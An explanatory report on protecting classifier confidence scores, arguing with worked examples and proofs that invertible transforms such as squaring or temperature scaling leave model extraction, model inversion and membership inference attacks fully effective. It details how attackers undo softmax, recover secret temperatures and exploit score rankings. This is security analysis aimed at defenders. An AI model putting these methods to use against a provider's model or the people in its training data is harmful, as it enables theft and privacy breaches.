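# Protecting classifier confidence scores: why invertible transforms leak information

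## What confidence scores are and who might misuse them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an email filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a wildlife camera's software sorts photographs by species. Many companies run such models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send an input and get an answer back. The customer never sees the model itself. Along with the name of the predicted class, the answer often includes a confidence score for each class, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours that class.

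Confidence scores are useful to customers, but also to people who want to copy the model or learn about its training data. A provider can withhold the scores or alter them before sending them out. The protection an alteration gives depends on what a user can still work out from the altered score. An altered score can look quite different from the original and still carry exactly the same information.

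### From an input to a confidence vector

In a neural-network classifier, the input passes through layers of arithmetic that end in one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They have no upper or lower limit. To turn K logits z₁ to z_K into something that reads like probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

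p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results all lie between zero and one and sum to one. Together they form the confidence vector.

A classifier with three classes, fox, dog and cat, might compute logits of 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Softmax takes their exponentials, 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each by their sum, 23.80. This gives a confidence vector of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the predicted class is fox. Softmax keeps the order of the classes and depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same vector. Those differences can be recovered from the confidence scores. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.844 divided by 0.114 is about 2, which is the fox logit minus the dog logit. Anyone who has the full confidence vector can therefore calculate the logits, up to a constant added to all of them.

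Predictions with a score of 0.844 are not necessarily right 84.4% of the time. Developers have to check this separately, and many networks turn out to be overconfident.

### Why customers want the scores

A label alone doesn't show whether a prediction is nearly certain or little better than chance. With scores, a bank can block a payment only when the fraud score exceeds, for example, 0.95, and can adjust that threshold as false alarms become more or less harmful. The classifier's users can also send uncertain cases to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages whose uncertain inputs are reviewed by security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to evade the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring.

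Scores can also help flag unfamiliar inputs. The fox, dog and cat classifier has no "tractor" class, so a photograph of a tractor still produces three scores that sum to one. Fairly even scores, such as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, hint that something is wrong. They are not a reliable sign, because networks sometimes give high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

All of these uses suffer if the provider distorts the scores, because a threshold of 0.95 no longer means what it did when the customer chose it. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence that adds noise, says that confidence vectors make the service more useful to honest customers but also give an attacker a signal for training a copy.

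### A user who can only ask questions

The attacker looks like any other customer. They can send any inputs they choose and read the answers, but cannot see the model's parameters, training data or internal calculations. Security researchers call this black-box access. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface the provider already offers for normal use. Some APIs return only labels, but most prediction APIs make softmax confidences available, according to *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026).

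Black-box attackers usually know what task the model performs. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 works, reports that in most studies the attacker can also obtain data from the same distribution as the training data. For a classifier of chest X-rays, this data might be a public collection of X-rays from other hospitals.

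Queries cost money and providers cap their rate, so Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, give the attacker a query budget. The attacker can use it to send the same input many times, or many slightly different versions of it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, notes that one attacker can spread queries over many identities, which weakens per-account caps.

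Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three rival AI laboratories ran more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe operators who split their requests among several providers and access routes to avoid detection. Both cases concern chatbots, which mostly return text, so they show how attackers make large numbers of queries but provide little evidence of what confidence scores leak.

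Wang and colleagues doubt that a provider could reliably detect and block such users. Heavy legitimate use and distributed copying can produce similar numbers of queries and similar inputs, so providers set their detectors cautiously to avoid banning paying customers, and some attackers get through. It is safer to assume that the attacker can make a great many queries.

### Three attacks, and two meanings of "inversion"

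**Model extraction** means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries, typically by training a new model to reproduce them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives: theft, where someone wants the model without paying to develop it, and reconnaissance, where an attacker studies the copy before attacking the original in some other way.

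**Model inversion** means reconstructing an input, or features of the training data, from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker might try to recover the typical appearance of a person a face classifier can recognise. *Invert AI Model*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of security techniques, links the attack directly to the confidence scores an API returns.

**Membership inference** means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, but its membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

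Researchers use "model inversion" in different ways. Hu and colleagues apply it to inferring a sensitive attribute of a record whose other attributes the attacker knows. In this report, it always means reconstructing inputs or training data. In discussions of altered scores, "inversion" can also mean undoing the alteration, which this report calls score recovery. Suppose that an API squares each score before returning it, so that 0.844 becomes 0.712. A user who takes the square root recovers the original score, but has not reconstructed a photograph or anything else about the data. An attacker may do both, first recovering the scores and then using them to reconstruct a face.

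### The attacker who knows the defence

The squaring example also shows how a defence can pass a careless test. Suppose the provider tests it only against an attacker who does not know about the squaring. That attacker trains a copy on distorted scores and gets a distorted copy, so the provider concludes that squaring works. But an attacker who knows about the squaring can recover the original scores by taking square roots before training.

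An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a stricter version for evaluations, in which the tester designs the attack after the defender has fully specified the defence, and is restricted only by the limits of the threat model, such as black-box access. Cryptographers have made a similar assumption since the 19th century, that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. For an API, the counterparts of the key are the model's parameters and any random numbers the provider draws. The method of altering the scores does not count as secret, because it may appear in documentation or a published paper, and users can often discover it by probing. For example, sending the same input twice will usually reveal fresh noise, and a run of scores that are all multiples of 0.05 reveals rounding.

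Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, supports this caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although the original evaluations had tried to include adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very little value as evidence. Altering scores is a different kind of defence, but the same reasoning applies because an attacker who gains by learning the method will try to learn it.

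### How researchers measure success

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copied model's accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly, from its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the original, mistakes included. If the original labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, a copy that agrees with it on all 100 has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a copy that labels all 100 correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. A thief who wants a working product needs only accuracy, but an attacker doing reconnaissance needs fidelity, because a weakness in a faithful copy is more likely to exist in the original as well. Their experiments measure only whether the labels agree, so a copy could have 100% fidelity and still produce confidence vectors very different from the original's.

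Membership inference needs other measures. The attacker computes a number for each record and flags the record as a member if the number exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. The area under that curve (AUC) summarizes it in a single figure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half, so it depends only on the order in which the attacker ranks the records.

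Averages of this kind can hide serious leaks. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two imaginary attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on everyone else, and one that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anybody. Averages can also overstate a threat. On an image classifier that they trained, a simple attack that treats low prediction error as a sign of membership was 60% accurate but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

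They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes as the usual practice. Even when the true-positive rate looks small, most of the attack's positive guesses can be correct. Among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 10 non-members and correctly flags 100 members, so about 91% of those it flags are members.

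Even this measure describes a whole set of records, so it can miss the person whose record is least protected. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that completely exposes one person's record and protects all the others, yet passes the standard tests. Adding more protected records to the test set would improve the defence's results further without protecting the exposed person.

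### Three ways to change a score

The clean score is the one the model computes, and the served score is the one the API returns after any change. Zhao and colleagues list perturbing, truncating and otherwise transforming responses among a provider's options, and *ADS-C* (2026) names five published defences against copying that modify the served probabilities. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise AI companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect copying, though again with chatbots in mind. For protection, the important difference between these methods is how much a user who knows the method can work out about the clean score.

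| Kind of change | Definition | Example for a clean score of 0.844 | What one served score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible | Two different clean scores never give the same served score | Squaring gives 0.712 | The clean score itself |
| Many-to-one | Some different clean scores give the same served score | Rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.8 | A range, here about 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Random | The same clean score can give different served scores | Adding noise gives 0.79 on one query and 0.88 on the next | An estimate with some error |

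Invertible and many-to-one changes are deterministic, so the same clean scores always produce the same answer. A random change can add noise before or after softmax; Wang and colleagues add it before softmax, to the logits. A provider can also combine these kinds of change, for instance by adding noise and then rounding the result.

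## Why an invertible transform removes no information

An attacker who knows an invertible transform can undo it, as with squaring. We can prove that such a transform removes no information either by converting any attack on clean scores into an equally good attack on served scores, or by measuring the information in each. Here S is the clean score, f is the transform and f(S) is the served score.

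### Undo the change, then attack

Let A be any attack designed for clean scores. A sends inputs, may choose later inputs based on earlier answers, and ends with a result, such as a copied model or a verdict on whether a record was in the training data. To use A against an API that serves f(S), the attacker runs a small program that passes each of A's queries to the API, applies f⁻¹ to the answer, and returns the decoded scores to A. Because f⁻¹(f(S)) = S, A receives exactly the scores that an undefended API would have returned. It therefore sends the same queries and reaches the same result or, if it makes random choices, reaches each possible result with the same probability.

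This is a simulation argument. The attacker can reproduce the undefended API's answers, so the result holds however success is measured. The copied model has the same accuracy and fidelity, the membership attack has the same ROC curve, and the person whose record is least protected is exactly as exposed as without the transform. The attacker needs no extra queries, only one calculation of the inverse per answer. If f is an increasing function of a single score and nobody has a formula for its inverse, the attacker can still find the clean score by repeatedly halving the range. Thirty halvings locate it to within a billionth.

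Conversely, someone who holds clean scores can compute f(S) and run any attack designed for served scores. This doesn't require an inverse, so it also applies to rounding, and to noise if the attacker draws noise of the same kind. As long as the provider computes the served score from the clean score alone, the change can't help the attacker, and it can hurt them only if it has no exact inverse.

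In *ModelGuard*, a defence against model extraction, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker first recovers the clean scores as well as possible and then trains a copy of the classifier on them. They point out that this covers attacks with no separate recovery step, because an attack that ends with a copy producing certain scores is equivalent to one that first recovered those scores and then trained on them.

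### Measuring the information

Let X be whatever the attacker wants to know. The mutual information I(X;S) is the average reduction in uncertainty about X, in bits, from seeing the score S. For example, if X is whether a record was in the training data, and both answers are equally likely, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. I(X;S) is then one bit if the score determines X and zero if the score is independent of X.

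The data processing inequality states that nobody can increase this quantity by processing S. If Z is computed from S alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;S). To prove it, count the information in S and Z together in two ways:

I(X;S,Z) = I(X;S) + I(X;Z|S)

I(X;S,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z)

I(X;Z|S) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has S. Since Z comes from S alone, this term is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives I(X;S) = I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z). The last term is never negative, and it is exactly the information about X that the processing destroyed.

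With Z = f(S), the inequality gives I(X;f(S)) ≤ I(X;S). Now treat f(S) as the starting point and S as the result of processing it with f⁻¹. The inequality then gives I(X;S) ≤ I(X;f(S)). Both can hold only if

I(X;f(S)) = I(X;S)

The same two steps work for other measures of leakage. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) treats the rule that processing can't increase leakage as a requirement for any reasonable privacy measure. *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2018) proves this rule for a measure of how far a release moves the attacker's beliefs on average.

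The proof depends on what happens when a transform merges scores. Suppose that one clean score raises the attacker's estimate of the probability of membership from 0.5 to 0.9, and another, equally common, lowers it to 0.1. If the provider returns the same value for both, the estimate stays at 0.5, because merging averages the attacker's beliefs and shifts in opposite directions cancel. An invertible transform gives different scores different values, so it doesn't cause this cancellation.

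### The simulation argument is stronger

Mutual information is an average, so like average accuracy it can hide serious leaks. Suppose one score reveals membership with certainty for half of all records and carries no information about the rest, while another indicates membership correctly 89% of the time for every record. Both provide half a bit per record, but only the first lets an attacker determine anyone's membership with certainty. Equal mutual information doesn't rule out a transform that turns one kind of score into the other. The simulation argument rules this out because it reproduces every attack exactly.

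For yes-or-no questions such as membership, this follows from a theorem by Blackwell, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019) use in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The theorem compares two releases of data by the lowest miss rate an attacker can achieve at each false-positive rate. The second release is at least as hard to exploit at every false-positive rate if and only if some algorithm, possibly a random one, can produce it from the first without knowing the true answer. Dong and colleagues show that comparing releases by some popular single-number measures, including Rényi divergence, doesn't guarantee that such an algorithm exists.

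The information argument covers more functions than the simulation argument because it requires only that an inverse exist, whereas the attacker in the simulation must be able to calculate it. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, but they do little to protect scores. A score with six decimals has only about a million possible values, so an attacker could compute f for each one and find the match. Honest customers also need to be able to read the scores, and the attacker, as a customer, could read them the same way.

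### Softmax and temperature, undone

As the fox, dog and cat example showed, a user can recover the logits from their softmax scores, except for a constant added to all of them. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that softmax pairs each set of logits summing to zero with exactly one confidence vector of positive probabilities. The user can reverse softmax by taking the natural logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms. For the example's scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, this gives 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, which are the original logits, 3, 1 and 0, minus their average.

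Researchers use the same step for ordinary purposes. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) applies it to language-model APIs, which typically return log probabilities rather than logits. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating groups of models, uses it to construct logits for models that output only probabilities, such as decision trees, and proves that the choice of offset doesn't affect the final result.

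Temperature scaling divides the logits by T before softmax. In terms of the confidence vector, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

p′_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

With T = 2, this means taking square roots. A clean vector of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.837, 0.447, 0.316), and dividing by the total of 1.600 gives a served vector of about (0.523, 0.279, 0.198). The model now appears much less confident. An attacker can undo the change by squaring the served probabilities, which gives (0.274, 0.078, 0.039), and dividing by their total. The result is (0.700, 0.199, 0.100), with a small discrepancy from rounding the served scores to three decimals. For any other temperature, the attacker raises the scores to the power T and rescales.

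Providers have a good reason to apply a temperature, because it brings overconfident scores closer to the classifier's actual accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026), a single temperature reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.8 to 2.8 percentage points. This helps customers, but it doesn't remove any information from the scores for an attacker who knows the temperature.

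Adding a known amount to one class's logit is just as easy to reverse. If the provider adds 2 to the cat logit, the fox, dog and cat scores become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Dividing the cat score by e² and rescaling restores the originals. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) derives a version of this reversal for language models that doesn't require the full list of probabilities. The user needs the probability of one reference word with an unchanged logit, before and after the addition.

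### Invertible between which quantities?

These proofs compare the output the attacker would see without the defence to the output they see with it. Even if the defence applies an invertible function inside the model, the map from the undefended output to the defended output may not be invertible.

The method that Zhao, Zhan and Shen propose, for example, passes every logit through the same increasing function, which the training procedure encourages to be invertible, and then applies softmax. Softmax discards the common offset of the new logits, and unless the function is a straight line, that offset is needed to recover the original confidence scores. If the function is cubing and there are two classes, logits of 1 and 0 stay at 1 and 0, while logits of 2 and 1.913 become 8 and 7. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the API returns a top score of 0.731 for both, although the clean top scores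 were 0.731 and 0.522. Cubing is invertible on logits, but cubing followed by softmax maps these two different confidence vectors to the same one.

They describe another calibration method, which chooses a separate temperature for each input based on its logits. This keeps the order of the classes within each answer, but it can turn different scores into the same score. For example, with two classes, a rule that always scaled the gap between the logits to 1 would give every input a top score of 0.731, except when the two logits are equal.

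A similar problem arises when the API returns only the highest probability. With two classes, the attacker can work out the other probability and undo the temperature. With three or more, they don't know how the remaining probability is divided, so temperature scaling is no longer an invertible transform of the top score. At T = 2, a served top score of 0.523 could come from the clean vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but with three classes the clean top score could be anything from about 0.55 to 0.71. With a thousand classes, it could be anything from about 0.55 to more than 0.99.

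That doesn't make it a reliable defence. The served top score now also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, which the clean top score alone doesn't reveal. The attacker loses some information about the clean top score but gains some about that division. A provider that squares the top score and returns nothing else has still applied an invertible transform.

### Secret transforms

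The simulation argument assumes that the attacker knows f. Suppose that the provider keeps the temperature secret. One example of a clean vector and its served version is enough to reveal it. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) proves a formula for this, using the probabilities of any two options before (p) and after (p′) the change, as long as the two differ:

T = ln(p_i / p_j) / ln(p′_i / p′_j)

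In the example above, ln(0.7/0.2) is 1.253 and ln(0.523/0.279) is 0.628. Their ratio is 1.99, which differs from 2 only because of rounding. The paper's targets were text generators, whose temperature affects which words they pick. The attacker estimates the served probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the words returned. The formula still works if the provider drops unlikely words and rescales the rest, because the rescaling cancels out of each ratio.

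An attacker can get such a reference pair if they saved answers from before the provider introduced the defence, or if the provider uses a publicly available model unchanged. A provider can also create pairs by treating customers differently. *Caliber* (Wang et al.) proposes adding noise to the scores of accounts that the provider has flagged as suspicious and giving other accounts clean scores. If a provider did this with a secret temperature instead of noise, an attacker with one account of each kind could send the same input from both and calculate the temperature.

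Even without pairs of original and transformed scores, an attacker can use what they know about typical scores. Suppose the API applies a secret increasing function to each input's top score and returns only the result. The attacker sends 1,000 ordinary inputs to the API and to a similar model of their own. If the API's hundredth-highest score is 0.81 and their own model's is 0.90, the function probably turns 0.90 into 0.81, because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores. The attacker can estimate the whole function by repeating this at other ranks, and the accuracy depends on how similar the two models are.

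The attacker can also try about 460 temperatures, which cover the range from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 1%. They can undo each one on the same set of answers and keep the one that works best on cases whose true labels they know. This takes more computing but no extra queries.

If such a secret has N equally likely values, it can hide at most log₂ N bits in total, however many answers the attacker collects. This is because the served answers and the secret together determine the clean answers, and the secret itself contains only log₂ N bits. For 460 temperatures, the limit is about 9 bits, which is negligible for someone copying a whole model. The bound does not rule out hiding whether a single record was in the training data, because that is only one bit.

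The cryptographers' rule that only the key should need to stay secret also has practical advantages. If a secret method leaks, the provider has to invent another, but it can replace a leaked key in minutes. Publishing the method also lets outsiders look for mistakes. A temperature is technically a key, but a poor one, because it has few plausible values and the provider uses the same value for every answer. Keeping it secret may slow some attackers down, but the provider shouldn't rely on that.

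### Rounding and finite precision

The proofs also assume that the API returns exact numbers. Real APIs return a limited number of digits, and a transform can move information into digits that the API drops.

If the logits of two classes differ by 2, the clean scores are 0.881 and 0.119. A temperature of 0.1 increases the gap to 20 and shrinks the second probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the API returns that number in full, an attacker can use its logarithm to recover the gap of 20, then multiply by 0.1 to get the original 2. If the API rounds to six decimals, it returns 1.000000 and 0.000000 for every clean top score above about 0.81, so the attacker can no longer distinguish 0.85 from 0.99.

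The rounding is what removes information here, since without it the attacker could undo the temperature exactly, but the temperature determines how much is lost. With no temperature change, the attacker could use six decimals to distinguish logit gaps of up to about 14.5, compared with 1.45 after the sharpening. Softening has a milder effect. At T = 100, the same two scores become 0.505 and 0.495. From three decimals, the attacker can recover the original gap of 2 to within about 0.2, compared with about 0.005 with no temperature change.

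The number format also affects what an attacker can recover. The common 32-bit format can store 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about seven significant digits, but it rounds 0.999999998 to 1. An attacker who receives both probabilities can therefore recover a gap that can't be recovered from the top one alone. An API that returns logarithms avoids this rounding problem, since the format can store −20 accurately.

Attack software can introduce its own errors. The code for reversing softmax in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a billionth to every probability before taking its logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. This is harmless for ordinary scores, but in the sharpened example it would change the recovered gap from 2 to 1.96. If the API had rounded the second probability to zero, the code would give a gap of about 2.07 whatever the true gap was.

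*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to run a small neural network backwards from its outputs, through both reversible and lossy steps, using 120 inputs and three inversion algorithms. At the output layer, every reconstruction was accurate to within 0.0001. Reconstructions got worse further back. The paper attributes this to limited numerical precision and to an operation called ReLU, which loses information by replacing every negative number with zero, rather than to the choice of algorithm.

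### Changes that depend on a secret key and the input

A provider can make a secret much harder to find by using a different transform for each input. For example, it could calculate a temperature from the input and a long secret key, using a cryptographic function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The provider could reverse every answer, but for the attacker the change acts like noise, because a reference pair reveals the temperature for only one input. Repeating a query returns the same answer, so the attacker has to average over near-duplicate inputs instead, as Wang and colleagues note about noise seeded by the input.

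The temperature must depend on the key as well as the input. Otherwise, an attacker who knew the method could calculate the temperature and undo the scaling.

A 128-bit key can hide at most 128 bits, so a large collection of answers still contains nearly everything it would have revealed about the model without the transform. The information argument therefore still applies almost in full. The simulation argument fails because the attacker can't compute the inverse without the key, and finding the key by brute force would mean trying up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is infeasible. Even so, a temperature leaves the order of classes within each answer unchanged, so the attacker can see that order whatever the key is.

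### A failed attack is not proof of hidden information

An attack can fail because the served scores lack the information it needs, or because the attack doesn't use information that is there. *TEMPER* (2026), which studies how much the numerical templates in face-recognition systems reveal about personal attributes, separates these two causes. It measures an attacker's log loss, a penalty that grows when the attacker assigns a low probability to the truth. The average loss is the lowest loss that anyone could achieve plus the attacker's shortfall from that ideal. The paper considers fixed, invertible transforms that multiply the template by a matrix and add a constant. These transforms leave the lowest achievable loss unchanged, so they can raise the attacker's loss only by increasing the shortfall, which the attacker can reduce by retraining or by undoing the transform. An attack can therefore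 prove that information leaks, but its failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

An earlier defence against model extraction distorts confidence vectors to mislead anyone training a copy of the classifier. When Tang and colleagues tested it on an image task with 256 categories, copies trained on clean scores reached 83.0% accuracy, while copies trained directly on the distorted scores reached 66.2%. When the attacker first trained a second network to estimate the clean scores, the copy's accuracy rose to 80.2%, so most of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker not correcting the distortion.

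*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) makes the same point about legitimate software. In its experiments, a server runs the altered data it receives through a classifier that has not been retrained. The classifier's accuracy can be low even though separate reconstruction programs recover private content from the same data. Poor performance by one program, whether legitimate or hostile, is therefore weak evidence about what the data contains.

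Standard tests can also miss leaks when the defence is more sophisticated than a rescaling. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) adapted a high-resolution model inversion attack and found that the usual evaluations significantly underestimate leakage. Measured leakage also depended on which classifier evaluated the reconstructions, even for identical images. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that several defences protected against existing attacks that used confidence vectors but had little or no effect on attacks that used only the predicted class.

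Removing the information, by contrast, limits every attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet. *TrustCLIP* (2026) is designed to do this by altering the features an image model extracts so that others can't rebuild the picture. Two quite different kinds of reconstruction program failed against it, although one adapted to the defence recovered more detail than an off-the-shelf version. According to the paper, these results are consistent with a real reduction in information. By the reasoning in *TEMPER*, two failures can't establish that, and a third kind of attacker might still succeed.

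## What an attacker learns from order alone

Suppose a provider passes its scores through an increasing function, and the attacker never works out which one. The attacker can't recover the clean scores but can still see which of two served scores is higher, and some attacks need only that information.

### Two kinds of ranking

One kind of ranking orders the classes within a single answer, which in the wildlife example gives fox, then dog, then cat. Another orders different inputs by one number from each answer, usually the top score. A photograph with a top score of 0.95 ranks above one with 0.80, whichever animals they show.

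A ranking of classes can reveal much more than the predicted label does. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a full ranking can carry up to 21.8 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the label. In practice it carries less, because a classifier produces some orders far more often than others.

A transform can preserve the ranking of inputs by top score while changing the order of classes within each answer, or the reverse. If a provider swapped the second- and third-highest scores in every answer, only the order of classes would change. Temperature scaling always preserves that order, but with three or more classes it can change the ranking of inputs.

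### Why an increasing transform leaves the ROC curve unchanged

In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker flags every record whose top score exceeds a threshold t. Suppose the provider replaces each score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing. Then s > t exactly when g(s) > g(t), so an attacker who moves the threshold from t to g(t) flags the same records, with the same true-positive and false-positive rates.

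Thresholding the served scores also can't flag any set of records that thresholding the original scores couldn't. Every threshold flags the records from the top of the ranking down to some point, and g leaves the ranking unchanged. The two ROC curves and the areas under them are therefore identical.

For example, suppose that three members have scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and three non-members have scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. The member scores higher in eight of the nine possible member and non-member pairs, all except 0.90 against 0.95, so the AUC is 8/9. Squaring turns the members' scores into 0.980, 0.941 and 0.810, and the non-members' into 0.903, 0.640 and 0.360. The member still scores higher in the same eight pairs, so the AUC is still 8/9.

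On the clean scores, a threshold of 0.85 flags all three members and one non-member. On the squared scores, the same threshold misses the third member, so the attacker has to lower it to about 0.72 to flag the same four records. They can choose the new threshold without knowing g. If they have 1,000 records that they know were not in the training data, they can set the threshold so that only ten of those records exceed it, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1%.

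*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) applies the same reasoning to classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. If the classifier answers a fixed share of inputs, an increasing transform of the confidence score doesn't change which inputs it answers. The paper applies this to histogram binning, a calibration method, but notes that binning gives many different scores the same value and so destroys the order among them.

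The proof therefore needs g to be strictly increasing. If the provider returned 0.95 for every score from 0.90 to 0.98, two of the three members would tie with a non-member. The AUC would stay at 8/9, because each tie counts as half, but the ROC curve would change. The attacker could flag only one member, instead of two, without a false positive.

### When temperature scaling reorders inputs

With two classes, the top score after temperature scaling is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two logits. For any fixed T, a larger gap gives a higher score, so the ranking of inputs never changes. With more classes, the top score depends on the gap Δ_j between the top logit and each of the others:

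top score = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ_j/T))

Two inputs can now change places:

| Logits | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.427 |
| (1.2, 0, −5) | 0.767 | 0.482 |

At low temperatures, the second-highest logit contributes most of the sum, so the ranking mainly reflects the gap between the top two logits. This gap is 2 for the first input and 1.2 for the second. At high temperatures, every class matters, and the ranking approaches the order given by the gap between the top logit and the average logit. This gap is 1.33 for the first input and 2.47 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The two inputs swap order at a temperature of about 1.18 and stay reversed at every higher temperature.

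Changing the temperature can also reorder inputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, whose top scores are 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380. The second image ranks first at T = 0.3 and last at T = 3.

Temperature scaling therefore preserves some rankings but can change others. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) correctly states that scaling never changes the model's decision and, with two options, never changes the ranking. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) claims more broadly that temperature scaling can't change the order of an image's pixels by uncertainty because it is a monotonic rescaling. The quality of that ranking did stay the same in its experiments, but the argument is valid only if each pixel has two possible labels. With more labels, scaling preserves the order of the logits but not necessarily the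 order of the pixels by top score.

Rabanser and Papernot give a similar three-class counterexample, but argue that such swaps are rare because the scores of two inputs cross only at isolated temperatures. Isolated crossings don't make swaps rare, because two inputs swap whenever their crossing point lies between the old temperature and the new one. The number of swaps therefore depends on how far the provider moves the temperature. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset with 100 classes, a temperature chosen to improve calibration had little effect on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

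In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) applied a temperature of 10 to a classifier of dog breeds. The AUC of a membership attack based on the top score fell from 0.781 to 0.698. For an attack based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, it fell from 0.782 to 0.608. AUC depends only on how an attack ranks the inputs, so the temperature must have changed both rankings.

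A third attack, in which a small neural network took the three highest scores as input, did not get worse, with an AUC of 0.783 before the change and 0.796 after it. Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect this is because temperature scaling is monotone and doesn't remove the information in the pattern of top scores. Monotonicity can't be the whole explanation, since the other two attacks did get worse. A more likely reason is that the network could compare the three scores with one another.

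An attacker can make such a comparison without a neural network. Dividing the top score by the second-highest gives a ratio whose logarithm is the gap between the top two logits, divided by T. The temperature scales this gap by the same factor for every input, so it can't change how inputs rank by the ratio. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tunes the temperature to improve rankings by other confidence measures, but not for this one, because tuning would have no effect. In the table's example, the first input has the larger ratio at both temperatures. Whether the ratio is as good a sign of membership as the top score depends on the model.

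### Climbing by comparison

Order across inputs also lets an attacker search for an input with a high score. For example, to find an image with the highest possible fox score, they can start with any image, change a few pixels at random, send both versions to the API and keep whichever scores higher. Then they change that image slightly and repeat. The search depends only on which score is higher. Squaring every fox score doesn't change that, so the attacker ends up with the same image after the same number of queries.

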